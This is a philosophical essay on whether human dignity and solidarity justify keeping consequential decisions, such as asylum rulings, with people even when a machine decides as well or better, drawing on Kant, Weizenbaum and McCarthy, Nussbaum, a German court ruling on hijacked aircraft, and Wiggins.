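# Human dignity and solidarity as grounds for limiting the delegation of decisions to machines

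## The question and the ideas it needs

Some philosophers hold that people should make certain decisions about other people, even where a machine would decide as well or better. The usual example is a judge passing sentence; others are officials who grant or refuse benefits and soldiers who choose targets. The case rests mainly on what human beings owe one another, rather than on the faults of machines, and its defenders appeal most often to dignity and solidarity. Dignity is the worth that every human being has and that nobody may trade against other goods. Immanuel Kant gave the idea its best-known modern form when he held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The British philosopher David Wiggins, in a 2008 lecture, used "solidarity" to mean the response of one human being to another simply as human, which forbids certain acts against anyone. Wiggins did not discuss machines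 there, but Tasioulas (2022) brought solidarity to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objecting to judgments by machines that "do not have a share in human solidarity".

If a machine decides at least as well as a person, can there still be a reason for a person to decide? An obvious answer is no, and Burck (1964) gave an early version of it in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, an article in *Fortune* magazine. He described the fear that computers would tempt people to hand over their moral and social decisions. He thought this fear would become moot if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too. Anyone who thinks a reason remains has to say what it is, and a few terms are needed to do that.

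### Terms

Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision. A navigation system only advises the driver, who can ignore the route it proposes. But a car-park barrier that reads a number plate and stays down has decided that the car can't pass.

A role is consequential if its holder makes decisions that seriously affect someone's liberty, livelihood, legal standing or life, as a council officer does when deciding whether to revoke a taxi driver's licence. A librarian's choice of books for the front table has no such effect, and hardly anyone would object in principle if software made it.

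The output value of a decision procedure is the worth of what it produces, and its process value is the worth of how it reaches its decisions. Suppose two sisters have to divide their late mother's furniture, and a valuer gives each of them exactly the pieces she would have received had they talked it through. The output is the same, yet most people would think the sisters had lost something, and what they lost is process value. Careful procedures also tend to give better results, but that benefit is part of their output value. How much the process matters depends on the task. Tasioulas observes that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer, so it hardly matters whether a doctor or a program reached the diagnosis. He thinks criminal sentencing is different.

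A pro tanto reason always counts, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch is right to be late if she stops to help an injured cyclist. She still owes her friend an apology, because the promise still counted. A pro tanto reason against delegating a decision to a machine is therefore weaker than a ban.

Consequentialism is the view that we should judge acts by comparing the value of their outcomes. A consequentialist would have no objection to reading her brother's diary if he would never find out and nobody would be worse off. Many people would say that she still wrongs him. Tasioulas suspects that one version of the view, on which the right act is whatever best satisfies human preferences, is close to a default among leading figures in AI. He objects that this version would allow the Romans to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators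 enjoyed it.

Consequentialists can count having a fellow human being decide a person's case as one good among the others in an outcome. But on the usual versions of consequentialism, enough small gains elsewhere, such as a few minutes saved for each of ten million applicants, will always outweigh that good.

### An asylum claim

In an invented case, a woman applies for asylum and says that a militia in her home province threatened to kill her after her brother reported on its smuggling. She has few documents, so her claim depends largely on whether her account is true. Officials used to settle such claims, but the asylum office now leaves them to a model. The model reads her file and recorded statement, decides, and issues a letter with reasons. No official looks at the letter before it takes effect.

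The officials used to get 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and the model gets 70 wrong. Half of the errors in each case are refusals of people who are in danger, so the officials sent 60 people in every 1,000 back to danger, and the model sends 35. Its errors fall no more heavily on one nationality or sex than on another, its letters are as clear as the officials' were, and the minister can switch it off at any time.

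Now suppose that the model refuses her and the refusal is correct because the militia has since broken up and she would be safe at home. She cannot complain of a mistake. Does she have any other complaint?

Most public argument about automated decisions concerns problems that this case rules out. People worry that a system will misjudge individuals, that its mistakes will fall on groups that are already worst off, or that nobody will be able to correct or stop it once institutions depend on it. These worries are serious, and in a real asylum office they might settle the matter before anyone considered dignity. But better engineering and oversight could in principle remove them, and most of them count equally against a careless or prejudiced official. A reason based on dignity or solidarity is supposed to hold even after all these problems are fixed. This makes it interesting but also hard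 to establish, since its defenders cannot point to a person whom the machine misjudged.

Asylum is also a suitable example because whether this woman would be in danger at home does not depend on who answers the question, so it makes sense to say that the model is wrong less often. It is less clear that a prison sentence can be correct independently of somebody's judgment, so it is harder to say what "decides better" means in that case.

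### The argument in four steps

In its general form the argument against delegation runs like this:

1. Persons have a standing that forbids some ways of treating them, or that entitles them to some kinds of treatment.
2. To let a machine settle a decision about a person is to treat her in a forbidden way, or to withhold something she is owed.
3. So there is a reason against delegating the decision.
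4. That reason has some weight even against better outcomes.

Dignity and solidarity are two ways of filling in step 1. Someone who starts from Kant's version of dignity holds that nobody may use a person as a mere tool, and then has to show that an asylum office does this to the woman when it runs her claim through a model. Someone who starts from solidarity holds that human beings owe certain things to every human being they meet, and then has to show that a human decider is one of those things.

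The two halves of step 2 also lead to different remedies. If the office has withheld something from the woman, it may be able to provide it another way. An official could go through the reasons with her and answer for them, while the model's decision stands. If the office has done something forbidden to her, a considerate conversation afterwards does not undo it.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Few people reject step 1 outright, although a consequentialist will read it as a claim about which outcomes are valuable. Most disputes are over steps 2 and 4.

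A critic of step 2 can say that the model does not use anybody, because it has no purposes of its own. Legislators wrote the test for asylum and a minister chose the model, so the woman's treatment comes from them. The critic will ask why that treatment is worse than what she would get from an exhausted official with forty files to clear by Friday. Some critics think the machine might even show her more respect than the official would.

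The figures are a problem for step 4. Bringing back the officials means accepting that 25 more people in every 1,000 will go back to danger, and those people have dignity too. The woman, if asked before the decision, might well pick the model. A defender of the argument can answer that the reason is only pro tanto, so it is outweighed here but would win if the model were barely better than the officials. That position is coherent, but something important is always at stake in a consequential role. If the reason gives way whenever that is so, it will limit delegation only where nobody much minded delegating. So a defender needs to say how much weight the reason has, or at least which gains in accuracy it can outweigh.

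### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an early statement of the view in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' sentences into questions. Weizenbaum rejected the inference that Burck had found obvious. He wrote that, however intelligent machines might become, there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). His examples included law cases, psychotherapy and planning battles, according to *What computers shouldn't do*, a teaching slide from the University of St Andrews.

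The SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, sets out the distinction between deciding and choosing that underlies the examples. Weizenbaum uses "deciding" for computation, which someone could eventually program, and "choosing" for what comes from judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, the asylum official chooses. According to the summary, Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers away from important decisions because he thought they would always lack compassion and wisdom. This objection could be about outcomes or about process. If the concern is that a judge without compassion reaches worse verdicts, a machine with a better record would answer it. But that record would be irrelevant if compassion matters even when the verdict would be the same.

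Weizenbaum also had a broader maxim, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes from a conference on computers and ethics: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". This maxim gives no reason to prefer a human decision-maker. If a state ought not to deport anyone to a war zone, doing so is wrong whether an official or a model makes the decision.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book harshly. A draft of his review circulated in the spring of 1976, and *Physics Today* printed a version the following January. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, protested to the magazine that it had let "the wolf tend the sheep", since McCarthy's own work was among the book's targets. Weizenbaum (1976) had already answered the draft in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy had read him as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully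 as people, but Weizenbaum pointed to a page where he had said he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. He agreed that the other claim McCarthy found in the book, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do, was "genuinely a main point".

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while cutting, but should still, at some level, see the patient as a whole person. He thought nobody should force or encourage patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and feared that a computer therapist would inevitably do so. He also thought it would spread an image of what it is to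 be human that would do too much harm to human culture.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, declined to use the word "cure" in that way. He wrote that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of the personality, it does not cure people. He thought it was too early to work on a computer therapist and knew of no candidate he would support. But he wanted to know what would be immoral about trying to build one, given medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects.

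McCarthy's question is a good one, and it covers much of Weizenbaum's case. A trial could look for a damaged self-image as a side effect. Harm to the whole culture would be much harder to detect by testing patients one at a time, but it is still a consequence to be weighed against the benefits. The question does not cover Weizenbaum's other claim, that treating someone as "less than a whole person" always dehumanizes him. This would apply even to a patient who left the program cheerful and well, or to an asylum applicant whose case the model had decided correctly. The claim combines versions of steps 1 and 2. Weizenbaum called it "simply a statement of fact", and he did not argue for it in his reply to McCarthy.

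He also argued that a computer's intelligence must always remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being. McCarthy countered that people who are deaf, mute and blind come to see the world in ways surprisingly similar to other people, even though their experience is very different.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, partly agreed with Weizenbaum. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and thought this would make a computer unsuitable as a judge or a psychiatrist. He called this a technical judgment, not a moral one, and it would no longer hold if a machine came to understand people well enough to do the work. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, placed no limit on how well a machine could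 understand people, and said a program might one day know more about human beings than they know about themselves. Kuipers's objection would not apply to such a program, but Weizenbaum's still would if he was right that some acts of thought should be left to humans however intelligent machines become.

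## What is wrong with using a person as a mere tool

Most appeals to dignity go back to the Formula of Humanity, a principle that Kant published in 1785. It requires each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" Kant meant the capacity to act on rational principles and to choose ends independently of inclination, as Pauline Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020). This capacity is inseparable from the rest of the person, so Kant often wrote simply of using a human being.

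Kant contrasted dignity with price. If a thing has a price, something of equal value can replace it. For example, if a taxi breaks down, another will do. Dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (Hanna and Kazim, 2021) quotes the passage where Kant draws this contrast. There he gives dignity only to morality and to "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality".

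Because of that condition, it matters who counts as capable. Hanna and Kazim, whose own theory is broadly Kantian, accept that some human beings lack dignity because they were born without the bodily basis of the relevant capacities or have permanently lost it. According to Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kant himself defended the enslavement of indigenous Americans and sub-Saharan Africans while he was writing about the Formula of Humanity, arguing that they were less capable of thought and action. She thinks he probably dropped this racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s.

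The contrast with price also leaves open whether two people matter more than one. The asylum office needs an answer because bringing back its officials would send more people into danger. Hanna and Kazim say that a person's dignity is infinitely more valuable than money or pleasure, and that saving two people is still twice as good as saving one. They appeal to Georg Cantor's arithmetic of infinite numbers. But in that arithmetic, twice an infinite number is the same infinite number, which suggests that saving two people is no better than saving one, so anyone who thinks the number of people matters needs a different argument.

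### Using people without wronging them

A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living, but neither does anything wrong. Kant objects only to using someone *merely* as a means, and philosophers have long tried to explain what "merely" adds. Samuel Kerstein reviews their attempts in "Treating Persons as Means," an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

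Even using another person is hard to define. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes him benefits from him but doesn't use him. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child falling through a balcony railing does something to the spectator but doesn't use her, because she is only in the way. On one account that Kerstein gives, you use someone if you intentionally do something to or with her to achieve an end, and you intend her presence or participation to help bring about that end. By this standard, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that he will also kill bystanders, does not use the bystanders, though he may still wrong them.

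Kant's main example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, or share the borrower's end. A passenger who plans to run off without paying does the same to a taxi driver. An honest passenger uses the driver too, but the driver knows what he is agreeing to and can refuse the ride. Kant said little more about what using someone merely as a means involves, and the main tests for it in the literature start from his remarks about the lender.

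### Consent and attitude

Onora O'Neill's test is whether the other person could consent. As Kerstein presents it, you use someone merely as a means if she has no chance to stop you by refusing. The test works well for coercion and deception. A mugger with a gun will take the wallet whether or not his victim agrees, and a repairman who invents a fault in a fridge keeps the customer from knowing what she could refuse. But a jogger who has collapsed cannot refuse either, and a passer-by who gives her CPR does nothing wrong. We could count only cases where the person who uses another has made her consent impossible. That would clear the passer-by, but it would also clear a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged.

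Christine Korsgaard asks whether the nature of the action makes consent impossible. Nobody can knowingly accept a false promise, because a lender who knew it was false would no longer be accepting a promise. Kleingeld objects that this test fails to condemn a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others. An extraordinarily altruistic patient could agree to that, so the surgeon would pass the test even if the actual patient had refused.

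If we ask instead whether the person actually consents, the surgeon fails, as he should. Kleingeld thinks the simple version of this test is still flawed. She imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments without caring whether they consent. One prisoner sincerely consents because he is convinced that the research will benefit humanity, and the dictator laughs at him. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses every prisoner merely as a means except this one.

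For Kleingeld, whether you use someone merely as a means depends on your own reasoning. You do so if you use her for your ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent to being used in that way. Consent obtained through deceit or manipulation does not count. In Kleingeld's view, the jogger poses no problem because the passer-by is helping her, not using her.

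Kerstein describes harder cases, in which consent does not determine whether using a person is wrong. A doctor enrolls an unconscious patient in a study of an experimental treatment that is his only chance of surviving his injuries. She uses him for research without his consent, yet few people would blame her. In a smaller example from G. A. Cohen, someone positions herself so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. Something can also be wrong even when the person consents, as when a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to go to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave, and she understands the offer and accepts.

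Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that consent matters only where acting without it would breach a duty that depends on the person's consent. This explains why we need permission to borrow someone's coat but not to stand in their shadow. It also means we have to know what people owe one another before we can apply the consent test.

Derek Parfit took the word "merely" more literally. On his rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and see them only as a tool, which means that we give no weight to their welfare or moral claims and would treat them in whatever way suited us best. A kidnapper who would do anything to her victim for the ransom meets this definition. So does a gangster who sees a barista only as a way of getting coffee, although he pays for it and does nothing wrong. A swindler who would withdraw his false promise if it were likely to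 bankrupt the lender does not meet it, even though Kant would certainly have condemned the swindler.

Kerstein concludes that using someone merely as a means may be several overlapping ideas rather than one. According to Kleingeld, Kerstein would also weaken Kant's absolute prohibition to a pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh. The weaker view is tempting when the stakes are very high, for instance if using one person without her consent would save a million from a nuclear attack. Kleingeld's reading keeps the prohibition absolute, but she is interpreting Kant and leaves the defence of his view for elsewhere.

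None of these tests helps the asylum applicant much, because they apply only if somebody uses her. The model has no ends of its own for her to serve, and the office decides her claim because the law requires it to. If the minister refused genuine refugees to deter others, he would be using her, but he could do that just as well with human officials. She cannot refuse to have the model decide her case, but applicants could not choose their official before the model was introduced either.

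### Treating a person as a thing

We can wrong people without using them. Mieth and Rosenthal (2022), in *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*, point out that we treat things as useful, as irrelevant or as obstacles, and can treat people in the same ways. Someone who walks past a stranger in desperate need treats her as irrelevant. Someone who spreads lies about a rival for a job treats him as an obstacle. Both fail to treat the other person as an end, though neither uses anyone. Sticker (2025), in *Treating as a Mere Enemy*, adds that we can treat people as dangers, which can involve exclusion as well as violence. An asylum office that regarded every applicant as a threat would be a clear example.

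Kleingeld agrees that the Formula of Humanity covers more than using people. A mine owner who knowingly dumps chemicals on his neighbour's land without asking her uses her merely as a means. If his chemicals get into her well because he didn't bother to check, he does not use her, but he still fails to treat her as an end.

Treating a person as a thing is called objectification, and the best-known analysis of it is by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, was mainly concerned with sex and pornography, but she also discussed slaves, factory workers and children. She distinguished seven ways of treating a person as an object:

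- instrumentality: treating her as a tool for one's own purposes
- denial of autonomy: treating her as unable to determine her own life
- inertness: treating her as unable to act
- fungibility: treating her as interchangeable with other people or with things
- violability: treating her as something one may break or break into
- ownership: treating her as something that people can own, buy or sell
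- denial of subjectivity: treating her experiences and feelings as things one need not take into account

People sometimes speak of objectification when only one of these features is present, but more often there are several. The features can also occur separately. A word processor is a tool, but it is useful because it is not inert, and the owner of a Monet would not accept just any other painting in exchange. Parents make decisions for small children, which denies them autonomy, without treating them as tools. Even using someone as a tool can be harmless. Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with using her lover's stomach as a pillow if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. But one feature can lead to another, as her example of slavery shows. Once an owner treats a person as a tool and denies her autonomy, he will find it hard to see what is wrong with beating her,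 except that it might damage the tool.

Several of the features do not fit the asylum applicant. Nobody owns her or uses her, and she acted on her own behalf when she made her claim. The model treats her as fungible in one sense, because it would give the same answer to anyone with the same file and statement. But asylum law should work like that, since an official who accepts one of two people in the same danger and refuses the other has made a mistake. Nussbaum's other example of fungibility, taken from Marx, is the worker whose employer would be just as happy with a machine. That example fits the officials who lost their jobs, not the applicant.

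Denial of subjectivity looks more promising, since the model may feel nothing about her fear. But it is hard to say that anyone has treated her feelings as unimportant if the people who set up the system took them seriously, for example by letting her record her statement in private and stop whenever she needed to.

The strongest charge is denial of autonomy. When the applicant says that a militia threatened her, she is vouching for it and asking to be believed. The model may treat her words only as evidence and estimate how often accounts like hers are true. She could reasonably feel that nobody had taken her word for anything. But officials also treat testimony as evidence when they look for hesitations and dates that don't match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, Rae Langton has proposed adding silencing to Nussbaum's list,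 meaning treating someone as if she could not speak. That would be a fair complaint if the applicant had no chance to answer doubts about her story. The office could address it by having the model ask her about those doubts before it decides.

Suppose that a clerk with a checklist replaces the model. He gives points for documents, consistent dates and militias known to be active in the province, and he refuses anyone with fewer than twelve points. He may not ask questions or depart from the list. Every feature on Nussbaum's list that fits the model fits him at least as well, and if the applicant could answer questions from the model about doubtful points in her case, the clerk silences her more than the model does. So Nussbaum's list can show what is wrong with a mechanical procedure, but a human being can carry out such a procedure too. Mieth and Rosenthal recall Avishai Margalit's description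 of the masters of grand palaces, who looked through their servants as if the servants were part of the furniture.

A defender of human deciders might reply that the clerk could at least look up and see a frightened woman. Susienka argues similarly in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of a life-altering decision, and that this should be a person who appreciates what is at stake for the individual. The clerk might lie awake over her case, but he might also blame the checklist for the decision. Susienka's argument is about something the office has failed to give the applicant, and she could be owed that even if nobody had treated her as a thing.

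### The hijacked airliner

The rule against treating people as objects is also part of German constitutional law, where its most famous application concerned shooting down hijacked aircraft, not decisions made by machines. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed a law in 2005 that allowed the minister of defence to have a hijacked aircraft shot down. The minister could do so only if warnings and attempts to divert the aircraft had failed, the hijackers evidently meant to use it to kill people, and there was no other way to stop them.

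Six people who often flew challenged the law and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* held that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life together with their dignity. The Court held that every person has dignity, whatever their mental or physical state, and that the state may not turn anyone into a "mere object". The people on board are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers. The state would also treat them as objects if it shot them down, because it would kill them "as a means to save others".

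The Court considered several arguments for the law and rejected all of them. Some argued that passengers accept the risk when they board, which the Court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, and the Court replied that dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. It also denied that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because this view treated them as part of a thing. It left open whether citizens might ever have to sacrifice themselves to save the state from destruction, because the attacks covered by the law did not threaten the state's existence. The Court accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but held that it may only use means that the constitution permits.

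The Court had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board. They could save themselves at any time by giving up their plan, and holding them responsible for their actions means treating them as persons.

Doubt about the facts also influenced the Court. A pilots' association told it that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside an airliner, and that they would usually have to guess the hijackers' intentions. The Court found it inconceivable that a law could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". Its reply to the argument that the passengers are doomed suggests that it would have decided the same way if the facts were certain, because it put the point about dignity first and mentioned the uncertainty as an additional reason.

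The claim that the state would kill the passengers as a means is open to criticism, because their presence on board does nothing to save the people on the ground. The air force would have even more reason to fire if the aircraft were empty. On Kerstein's account, the passengers are like the bystanders whom the bomber pilot foresees he will kill. The Court could have reached the same verdict by saying that the state would treat the passengers as irrelevant, but a minister who gave the order in anguish would hardly be treating them that way. Wiggins might accept the verdict but explain it differently, since he traces our horror at killing to solidarity rather than to a rule about means.

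A more basic criticism is that the people on the ground have dignity too. If the state lets the aircraft reach them, the passengers still die, and so do many more people. The Court's position makes sense only if there is an important difference between killing people and failing to save them. Many philosophers believe there is, but saying that the state treats the passengers as objects does not explain that difference.

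Opponents of autonomous weapons make similar appeals to dignity. This judgment is a precedent for the idea that dignity can outweigh a better outcome, but it does not show that dignity requires a human to decide. Under the law that the Court struck down, a minister would have made the decision, and the Court still held that the decision would treat the passengers as objects.

### Is dignity an empty word?

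The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that whether the state has treated someone as a mere object depends on the case. A sceptic will say that the phrase therefore adds nothing to the reasoning, and that judges use it to announce conclusions they reached on other grounds. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin similarly argued in a 2003 editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed in "The Stupidity of Dignity" (2008). He added that people disagree about what is dignified, that they happily give up some dignity for a medical examination, and that governments have often used the idea to restrict harmless behaviour.

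If Macklin is right, the asylum applicant has little left to complain about. She chose to apply, she told her story, and the model correctly rejected her application. The model's decision interfered with her autonomy no more than an official's would have.

The vagueness of dignity is also a practical problem for regulators. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) studied the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, which sorts systems by the risks they pose, including risks to fundamental rights. Under such a law, companies and inspectors need to know what counts as a risk to dignity, and existing rules such as data protection law give them little guidance. Orwat and colleagues say that somebody has to choose between the possible meanings of dignity, and they want a public and scientific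 debate about the choice.

Hanna and Kazim try to refute the sceptic by asking whether she could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of her skin colour or religion. She will say no, and they claim that any sufficient reason she gives will amount to an appeal to her own dignity. But she could say that she wants to keep living and that nobody asked her permission. Those reasons concern her interests and autonomy, and Macklin thinks dignity adds nothing to these.

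Cases in which someone has dignity but little or no autonomy are a more effective reply to Macklin. A toddler has very little autonomy, and her parents rightly decide almost everything for her, but selling her would be a grave wrong. German law also protects people's dignity after death, when they can no longer make choices. Macklin could answer that respect for persons covers these cases, but then she would be giving dignity another name, and the idea would not be empty. Pinker's example of a medical examination is easier to answer, because it concerns dignified appearance. A patient in a hospital gown may look undignified, but she keeps all the worth that Kant had in mind.

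Two other philosophers say more precisely what dignity involves. Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), connects it with the high rank that nobles once held and that modern societies have extended to everybody. A rank brings particular entitlements. Waldron stresses that a court treats the person before it as someone who can explain herself and whose point of view deserves attention, which is more than leaving her free to choose. On this view the applicant has a right to a proper hearing. If she could explain her case to a model, answer its questions and get replies to her objections, that would go some way towards providing one, unless her rank also entitles her to be heard by another human being.

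Michael Rosen, in *Dignity: Its History and Meaning* (2012), emphasises respectful treatment. We can avoid violating someone's rights and still fail to treat her with respect. Guards who laugh at a prisoner while they search him lawfully wrong him in this way, and the wrong has little to do with his autonomy. The applicant can say that it is disrespectful to leave a decision about her life to a machine, which is a clearer complaint than that the office used her.

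Whether she is right depends partly on what people think the practice expresses. People don't feel insulted by a cash machine, but most would be hurt to learn that a friend had let a computer compose a letter of condolence to them. An asylum decision is more personal than a cash withdrawal, but applicants don't expect it to come from a friend. If the problem is disrespect, an applicant might also have less reason to complain after an unhurried interview with the model than after ten minutes with an impatient official.

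## Wiggins on what human beings owe one another

Wiggins (2008), in *Solidarity and the Root of the Ethical*, tried to explain why there are things nobody may do to another person. He started from the way people react when they come face to face, rather than from dignity or a rule about using people as means, and asked what any stranger can demand of any other. The text, which he gave as a lecture at the University of Kansas, opens with a puzzle from the French Revolution.

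### The benevolent revolutionaries

The writer Chateaubriand was scornful of the members of the National Convention, which governed France from 1792 to 1795. He described them as people who took small children for walks, wept at the children's games and prided themselves on their benevolence, and who also, with deep compassion, had their neighbours beheaded for the greater happiness of the human race.

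Wiggins asks where exactly the revolutionaries' inconsistency lies. Benevolence is the wish that other people should be happy. If we apply it consistently, we give everybody's happiness the same weight, as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, insisted. Suppose the revolutionaries sincerely believed that ten executions would make millions of people happier. They could pity the ten, but sparing them would give their happiness more weight than anyone else's. On this understanding of benevolence, the revolutionaries were consistent and Chateaubriand's scorn is misplaced.

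Wiggins thinks this understanding of benevolence is mistaken. In his view, real benevolence must be guided by a concern for each individual that does not shrink when we set it against a large total. He calls this concern solidarity. He considers the revolution's word, "fraternity", but rejects it because a brother owes his sister special consideration, and nobody can give special consideration to everyone. He also sets aside the political meanings that nineteenth-century writers gave "solidarity" when they linked it to state socialism, mutual insurance and various compromises between socialism and liberalism.

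Wiggins draws on the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In "Morality, Action and Outcome" (1985), Foot wrote that a morality that forbids automatically sacrificing one person for the good of many secures for each individual a moral space "which others are not allowed to invade". One person should not want serious evil to come upon another, even to spare more people the same loss. Foot did not mean this as a rule of thumb for producing the most welfare. She suggested that under a good moral system, it must be possible to ask something of every individual because of the good the system does that individual. It would be hard to make that appeal to someone about to be killed under a system that allows killing whenever it produces more good overall.

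Foot said only that there seems to be "a kind of solidarity between human beings". Wiggins wanted to know what this solidarity consists of and where in human nature it comes from.

### What Hume left out

Wiggins goes back to David Hume's genealogy of morals, an account of how morality could have grown out of simpler human feelings. Hume begins with self-love and a weak benevolence. In a village with one well, for example, each villager gains if the others are considerate, so each encourages consideration and discourages selfishness in the others, partly out of self-love and partly out of goodwill. In time, words such as "good" and "foul" stop expressing one person's private situation and take on a shared meaning. Sympathy helps this happen. Hume compared it to the way one violin string makes another sound if the two are equally tight. The result is a common standard for judging people's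 characters and actions, which gives people a stronger motive to act on something other than self-love.

Some of the virtues in this standard only confirm what people do anyway, as when a parent rushes to help a child. Hume calls others, such as honesty, justice and keeping promises, artificial because they depend on people coordinating. Everyone gains from a practice of promising, and people come to find a moral beauty in keeping it up.

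Wiggins admires Hume's account but thinks three things are missing from it. Hume says little about what happens when human beings recognise one another, almost independently of any moral education. He does not fully explain why we are horrified when innocent people are slaughtered, or when someone repays kindness with gratuitous harm. A weak goodwill towards others seems too mild to produce such a reaction. Hume also sets no clear limit on what public-spirited people may take from the losers to benefit the winners.

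Hume would not have supported executing people to promote the general happiness. He held that the whole system of justice benefits every part of society, and he thought there was something sacred about consent. Wiggins shares these convictions but thinks Hume's genealogy does not show where they come from. Hume also could not have foreseen what Bentham, the French revolutionaries and the utilitarians of the nineteenth century would do with his ideas.

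### The passer-by and the billboard

To fill the gaps, Wiggins turns to an essay on the *Iliad* by the French philosopher Simone Weil. Weil observed that we step aside for a passer-by differently than for a billboard, and that we move about our own room differently when we have a visitor. Unlike a billboard, a passer-by is also trying to get past us. Each of us guesses which way the other will go, and sometimes we both step to the same side and have to start again.

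According to Wiggins, we recognise in the passer-by a being who will try to make sense of us while we try to make sense of her. We expect her to have roughly the same idea of what is reasonable as we do, and to return good treatment or retaliate against bad. She is "one of us", someone who may consent or refuse. This awareness comes before any moral judgement; we do not infer it from evidence and then decide that she deserves some room. Hegel and Levinas wrote about the same awareness, but Wiggins prefers Weil because she does not intellectualise it.

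Someone who treats a person like a billboard must either fail to see her or be ready to suspend the impulses that go with seeing her. People have often suspended them. Weil's passage goes on to describe men whom an armed enemy could kill at any moment, and around whom others move as if they were not there. But armies have to drill their recruits, because some people find it hard, even in danger, to set aside the influence of another human presence. In ordinary life, anyone who seriously considers killing somebody has to overcome a whole set of habits of mind and feeling. Wiggins thinks the prohibition on killing is rooted in this resistance.

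Weil may support Wiggins's view less than he hopes. Critical Legal Thinking's *Bridging the Infinite Distance Between Us* (2025) presents a bleaker reading of her, in which a free person does not see someone without equal power as another person at all. If that is right, recognition fails where people need it most, for example when an official faces an asylum applicant who has no power over him. Whatever Weil believed, this seems too bleak as a description of human beings. Most people handle a sleeping baby quite differently from a parcel, although the baby has no power over them. Wiggins's version fits such cases better because it treats indifference to the powerless as the suspension of a response people normally have.

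### A debt that everyone owes in full

If I can recognise you as a person, you can recognise me as one, and so can a great many others. Hume called this group "the party of humankind". Wiggins asks how its members must treat one another to stay loyal to it, and he finds a model in Roman law, as the French civil code of 1804 adapted it.

Suppose Anna and Ben borrow 100,000 euros from a bank to buy a house together. If each of them owed half and Anna went bankrupt, the bank would lose up to 50,000. A cautious bank therefore stipulates that they owe the money *in solido*, which means that each of them is liable for all of it. The bank can demand the full 100,000 from either of them, but it cannot collect more than that in total. If Anna disappears, Ben still owes the bank the full amount, and what Anna then owes Ben is a matter between the two of them. Lawyers call the borrowers' position passive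 solidarity.

Two private lenders, Clara and Dev, could take the bank's place and put up 50,000 each. To protect themselves, they could stipulate that either lender may demand everything still owed from either borrower. Each lender's right to claim the whole debt is called active solidarity. Clara could then require Ben to pay the full 100,000, although she lent only half of it, or the remaining 70,000 if the borrowers had already repaid 30,000. She and Dev would settle their shares between themselves.

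Wiggins then broadens the model so that the debt need not be money, nobody has to have agreed to it, and a person can be both creditor and debtor. This leaves a *solidum*, a whole thing that every human being may demand of every other. Each person owes all of it to every other, rather than a share divided among the world's population.

The model does not fit perfectly, because if Ben pays the bank 100,000, Anna no longer owes it anything, but if Ben refrains from robbing a stranger, Anna still has to refrain too. This difference helps to explain why the solidum has to be modest. People can all leave everyone else unharmed at the same time, but they could not all cook dinner for everyone else. Wiggins reaches a similar conclusion from the motto of Dumas's three musketeers, "all for one and one for all". The musketeers are friends, whereas most human beings are strangers to one another, so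 what any of them can demand of any other must fall well short of what people can demand only of their friends.

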